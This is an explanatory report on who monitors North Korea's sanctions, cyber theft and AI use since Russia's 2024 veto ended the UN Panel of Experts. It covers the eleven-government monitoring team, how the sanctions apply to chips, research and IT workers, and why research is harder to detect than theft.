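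Hostility to the sponsors is a more convincing explanation for North Korea's vote on military AI than for its vote on autonomous weapons. The sponsors of the military AI draft, the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), included South Korea, the Netherlands, the United States, the United Kingdom and France. The autonomous weapons draft had more varied sponsors, and North Korea had abstained only a year before, so its closer relationship with Russia is the more likely reason for that vote.

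## Who monitors North Korea's AI and cyber activity since the UN panel ended

North Korea's votes and speeches contain almost nothing about how it uses AI. Most public evidence of its AI use comes from outsiders who look for breaches of UN sanctions. Until April 2024, the most widely accepted source was the UN's Panel of Experts.

### How the Panel of Experts worked

The Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006, after its first nuclear test. The 1718 Committee, made up of all 15 Council members, oversees them. In 2009, after a second test, the Council created the panel to investigate violations for the committee. The UN Secretary-General appointed its eight members, according to Davenport's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* (2024). The panel always included experts from the five permanent Council members, Japan and South Korea, according to Green, Gowan and Ungar's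 International Crisis Group analysis, *Plugging a New Gap in Monitoring Sanctions on North Korea* (2024). The experts had to be independent, but some were long suspected of answering to their governments.

The panel analysed information from UN member states and made its own visits. It usually produced a midterm and a final report each year, and its last report ran to 615 pages. It could propose people and companies for the sanctions list but had no enforcement power. The committee decides by consensus, and only national governments can freeze an account or stop a shipment.

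By the time the panel ended, cyber theft had become a large part of its work. *Russia's Veto* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the panel was investigating 58 suspected attacks on cryptocurrency companies. In 2023 the panel also estimated that North Korea had between 3,000 and 10,000 IT workers abroad, programmers who take remote jobs with foreign companies under false identities and hand over most of their pay. It is unconfirmed whether the panel's last reports covered AI research.

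### The vote of 28 March 2024

The panel needed a new mandate every year, and Russia and China both voted for one in March 2023. In March 2024, 13 Security Council members voted to renew the mandate, China abstained, and Russia vetoed the draft resolution (Security Council Report, *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal*, 2024).

During the negotiations, Russia asked for a clause that would end the sanctions themselves unless the Council renewed them each year, which would have let any permanent member end them with a single veto. China wanted to drop the midterm report and require the committee to endorse reports before they went to the Council. The United States, which wrote the draft, offered to keep the midterm report confidential and have the Council review the sanctions within about a year, but this satisfied neither Russia nor China.

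Russia argued that the sanctions had failed to achieve their aims, burdened ordinary North Koreans and no longer reflected reality. Its ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, accused the panel of spreading "biased information". France, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States replied that Russia wanted to stop the panel reporting on "Moscow's own violations of Security Council resolutions". Russia was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine, and the sanctions ban North Korea from exporting arms.

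The accusation is plausible, because recent panel reports had discussed the arms trade and, as Green and colleagues note, the panel was taking a growing interest in Ukraine. Russia had other motives too, since it was campaigning against UN sanctions more widely and had blocked those on Mali the previous August. But it had tried to narrow the panel's work in 2023 and still voted for renewal, so the arms purchases, rather than its general complaints, explain why it changed its vote a year later.

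The panel stopped work on 30 April 2024. The sanctions have no expiry date and still bind every UN member. The committee also continues to operate. On 13 November 2026 it amended an entry on its sanctions list, according to a UN notice in Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026).

### How the sanctions apply to AI

The main provisions that bear on AI do not mention it. They restrict equipment, research and labour.

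Resolution 2397, reproduced in full in the United Nations' *Security Council Tightens Sanctions on Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2017), requires states to prevent the supply to North Korea of "all industrial machinery (HS codes 84 and 85)". The codes come from the Harmonized System, which customs services worldwide use to classify goods. Chapter 84 covers machinery, including computers, and chapter 85 covers electrical equipment.

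Selling North Korea a graphics processor, the kind of chip on which developers train most AI models, would breach the resolution unless the 1718 Committee had exempted the sale. *The tariff classification of an External Graphics Processing Unit from Taiwan* (2025), a September ruling by U.S. Customs and Border Protection, puts such a device under code 8473.30, which is in chapter 84. The ban covers whole chapters of the customs code, including chapter 84, so it would apply even if the buyer were a school or the device were not "industrial machinery" in the ordinary sense. The paragraph that contains the ban excepts only spare parts for civilian airliners, but the committee can grant exemptions case by case, for humanitarian work or for other purposes consistent with the resolutions' aims.

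This ban applies to goods. A North Korean programmer who rents time on the same processor in a foreign data centre imports nothing, so customs officers would have nothing to inspect. Other sanctions might still apply, such as the freeze on the assets of listed organisations.

For research, the relevant text is paragraph 11 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2321 (2016)*. States must "suspend scientific and technical cooperation" with people or groups who represent North Korea or have its official sponsorship. Medical exchanges are exempt, and the paragraph allows other cooperation under two procedures:

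- In nuclear science, aerospace and advanced manufacturing, the 1718 Committee must first decide that the activity will not contribute to North Korea's nuclear or missile programmes.
- In all other fields, the foreign partner's own government makes that decision and notifies the committee in advance.

A joint paper on machine translation with a state university in Pyongyang would fall under the second procedure. A paper on aircraft navigation would probably count as aerospace and need the committee's approval, which any of its 15 members could block. Most AI research is closer to machine translation, so the government whose researchers want to take part decides. Russia, whose 2024 treaty with North Korea provides for joint AI research, could declare a project harmless, notify the committee and go ahead. Since the panel ended, the committee has had no investigators to check such a judgement.

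The same resolution clarifies an existing ban on specialised teaching that could help the nuclear or missile programmes. Its list of subjects includes advanced electrical engineering but not computer science, though the list is explicitly not exhaustive.

Resolution 2397 also required governments to send home, by December 2019, North Koreans earning income in their countries. A North Korean programmer who builds AI software for a client from an office in China is therefore working there in breach of the resolution, but the repatriation rule does not cover one who does the same job from Pyongyang.

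### The team that replaced the panel

In October 2024 eleven governments formed the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to continue the panel's work. They are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

| | Panel of Experts | Monitoring team |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Security Council resolution, with yearly renewal | Founding document of the eleven governments |
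| Members | Eight experts, including one each from China and Russia | Eleven governments, without China or Russia |
| Evidence | Submissions from UN members, its own visits and inquiries | The eleven governments, private companies, open sources |
| Publication | Usually two broad reports a year | Three reports by September 2026, each on one subject |
| Enforcement | None | None as a team, but its members can impose national sanctions |

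The team has better access to evidence in some ways than the panel had. MSMT's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), its October cyber report, used material from sources including the cryptocurrency-tracing firm Chainalysis, Google's security firm Mandiant and the freelance platform Upwork. *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025), from the North Korea specialist website 38 North, called the report one of the most comprehensive overviews of the country's cyber activity.

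Much of it is hard to check, however, because dozens of footnotes read only "MSMT Participating State information", without identifying which government supplied a claim or how it knew. The team stated that multiple sources, including companies and open sources, corroborated the contents, but readers cannot confirm this for claims with only those footnotes.

### Cryptocurrency theft and IT workers

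According to the MSMT, North Korean hackers stole at least $1.19 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024 and at least $1.65 billion between January and September 2025. The 2024 total includes only thefts that the member governments could attribute to North Korea with high confidence, so the real figure may be higher. In January 2026 the US State Department added $400 million for the last three months of 2025, which brought that year's total to more than $2 billion (Global Sanctions, *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report*, 2026).

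Most of the money stolen in 2025 came from one theft, at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit on 21 February. The hackers first targeted a developer at the company that supplied Bybit's wallet software. They probably posed as recruiters and sent the developer malicious code disguised as a job test. This gave them access to the supplier's cloud account, where they changed the web page on which Bybit's staff approved transfers. When the staff approved what they thought was a routine transfer, they gave the hackers control of the wallet. The method depended on deceiving people, and nothing in the team's account suggests that it required AI.

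The team's estimates for IT workers are less certain. It estimated that they earned North Korea between $350 million and $800 million in 2024, and that 1,000 to 2,000 were abroad in early 2025, mostly in China, with 450 to 1,200 at home. The number abroad is far below the panel's 2023 estimate. Some workers went home during and after the pandemic, but the team cited the wide range of estimates as a sign of how hard the workers are to count.

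The income estimate is high for the number of workers. The team puts average earnings abroad at $10,000 a month and thinks workers in North Korea may earn about the same. At that rate, 1,450 to 3,200 workers would bring in roughly $170 million to $380 million a year, and even the higher figure barely reaches the bottom of the income range. The team calls its headcount conservative, so there may be many more workers than it has found. A few very high earners could also explain part of the gap.

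The MSMT's third report, *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (September 2026), covers North Korean workers abroad more generally. It estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 of them work in at least 17 countries and that they earned the government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. Some build military drones for Russia at a factory in Tatarstan. This time the team notified 35 countries before publication and included replies that added new information.

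### What the monitors know about AI

Only one paragraph in the cyber report's more than 130 pages is directly about hackers' use of AI tools. According to MSMT, hackers use chatbots to write more convincing phishing messages and develop malware. Two of the main groups that steal cryptocurrency obtained ChatGPT accounts. One of them, TraderTraitor, which carried out the Bybit theft, also acquired accounts for the Chinese service DeepSeek in 2025.

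The report also describes IT workers using AI for fraud. They create faces for false profiles with image generators, and Mandiant found two suspected workers using AI writing tools while looking for jobs. Some offer AI development as a skill, and one project in the United Kingdom was an AI web application. These workers therefore have some practical experience building AI products, but the report does not establish that they can train advanced models or that they pass what they learn to the military.

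AI companies can provide more direct evidence because they see what users ask their models to do. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that North Korean users had asked its tools for help with debugging code, intrusion software and cryptocurrency. But a company sees only the activity on its own service, and can link it to North Korea only if it recognises who is behind the accounts. It cannot see what people do with open models they download and run on their own computers.

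Criminal charges cover less than general estimates but are more specific, because an indictment names a person and describes particular acts. In July 2024 the United States charged Rim Jong Hyok over ransomware attacks on American hospitals and other healthcare providers. The charges concern hacking and extortion, not AI research, and a court will test the evidence only if he stands trial.

The UN also adopts resolutions on human rights in North Korea, but it is unconfirmed whether the one from November 2026 mentions AI or digital surveillance. The United States withheld its support for the first time in 21 years because the text referred to the International Criminal Court, according to *US declines to support UN resolution on North Korean human rights* (Kim, 2026).

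### How much the end of the panel matters

Green and colleagues write that most states accepted the UN panel's reports as impartial and reliable, that many governments used them to improve customs and export controls, and that companies used them to check business partners. In May 2024 they expected Russia and China to dismiss any replacement outside the UN, and thought other governments and companies might rely on it less. The monitoring team has tried to reach the same audience, for example by presenting its cyber report at a side event, available on UN Web TV as *Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) 2nd Report Rollout Event*. But the team still represents only eleven governments, all critics of North Korea.

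Pyongyang called the team a US-backed "ghost group" in September 2026, as Hou (2026) reports in *North Korea denounces MSMT as 'ghost group' over its overseas labor findings*. North Korea would reject any body that investigated it, so its objection is poor evidence that the team lacks credibility. China's reaction matters more because most of the IT workers are there. In 2024 one of the team's members gave Beijing details of four groups of these workers, and China has not indicated that it acted on this information. It did send home other groups of North Korean workers that year.

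The panel had serious weaknesses too. Its Chinese and Russian experts regularly disputed their colleagues' evidence, and in 2021 the Chinese expert added dissenting footnotes to a report. Because the team's coalition doesn't include China or Russia, it avoids these disputes and could list the Chinese banks that North Koreans use to launder money. The 2024 draft that Russia vetoed would have kept the panel but made its midterm reports confidential.

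Enforcement may also have suffered. In June 2026 a Seoul-based human rights group reported that North Korea's banned coal exports had recovered without UN oversight (AsiaOne, *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses*, 2026). The timing is consistent with this, but North Korea also broke the sanctions throughout the panel's 15 years, and the trade depends on networks in China and Russia that the panel had no power to close. The team's work has had some effect among governments that already agree with it. In October 2026 eleven countries and the European Union issued a statement welcoming new American, Australian and EU sanctions over cyber activity and overseas workers, which Pyongyang dismissed (The Korea Times, *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'*, 2026).

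The team publishes detailed evidence on cyber theft, so the end of the panel has mainly reduced the legitimacy of that monitoring. The loss may be greater for AI research, because the panel's mandate covered all the sanctions, including those on scientific cooperation, while the team chooses one subject at a time and has not yet devoted a report to science.

### Why theft is easier to see than research

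Outsiders can detect some of North Korea's cyber activity because the country has to use foreign networks to carry it out. Victims of cryptocurrency theft notice the loss, and a public record shows where the money went. North Korean IT workers have to contact foreign employers and receive payment. Hackers who use ChatGPT leave records on an American company's servers.

A laboratory in Pyongyang that trains a model on its own computers may not leave any such trace. Outsiders may learn of it from a published paper, an intercepted shipment of chips or a state media report on a new drone, but North Korea controls much of what appears in its papers and state media. The monitors' reports contain little about AI, which is therefore weak evidence that the country does little AI research of its own.
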